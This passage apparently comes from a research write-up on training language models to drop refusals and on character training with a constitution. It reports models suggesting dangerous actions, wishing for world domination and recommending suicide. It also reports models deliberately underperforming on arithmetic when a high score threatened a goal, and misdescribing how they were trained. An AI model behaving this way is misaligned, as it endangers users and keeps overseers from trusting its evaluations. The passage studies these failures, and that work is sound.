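In other ways the training had broad effects. Examples in English also made the Qwen models comply with harmful requests in Chinese. Refusal training carries over less well to some languages, though Chinese is an easy case for a Qwen model. As a side effect, Jinx sometimes suggested dangerous actions in reply to harmless questions and expressed a wish for world domination. OpenAI had seen similar behavior in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*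 (2025), that model recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject, and further training on harmless human-written data made this worse.

These models are good evidence that safety training isn't the only kind that can be shallow, if "shallow" means that training changes what a model does more than how it describes and judges its own behaviour. A commenter on the study took the regret as a sign that refusal is mostly a surface response. But the regret may instead show how deeply safety training had affected the models, since those that the researchers trained for their main experiments had already been through it. The same could be true of the existing helpful-only models, but how most of them were trained isn't public.

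The study doesn't cover the first few tokens of a reply. To compare how the two kinds of training affect those tokens, researchers could measure the KL divergence between a helpful-only model and the original model along the same harmful answers. If compliance training also changes mostly the opening tokens, this pattern is probably a general result of training on replies that continue as they begin. Qi and colleagues cited evidence that the difference between chat and base models shrinks as ordinary replies go on.

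Khursheed and colleagues then tried character training. They wrote a constitution for a helpful-only model and trained models on questions about it, in some cases adding synthetic documents. These models rarely expressed regret about their answers, were less likely to express harmful wishes, and more often followed a system prompt to refuse. The Haiku version trained without the documents often quoted the constitution in its reasoning and wrote that it didn't need to think about safety, while the version trained with them mostly just did the task.

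Even so, the models trained on documents often described themselves as helpful, honest and harmless when asked how they had been trained. They were also more likely to underperform deliberately on arithmetic when a good score threatened a goal they had been given. Character training made the models' behaviour more consistent, but the researchers still had to specify particular behaviours, such as obeying refusal instructions in a system prompt, because these did not follow from a general description of the character.
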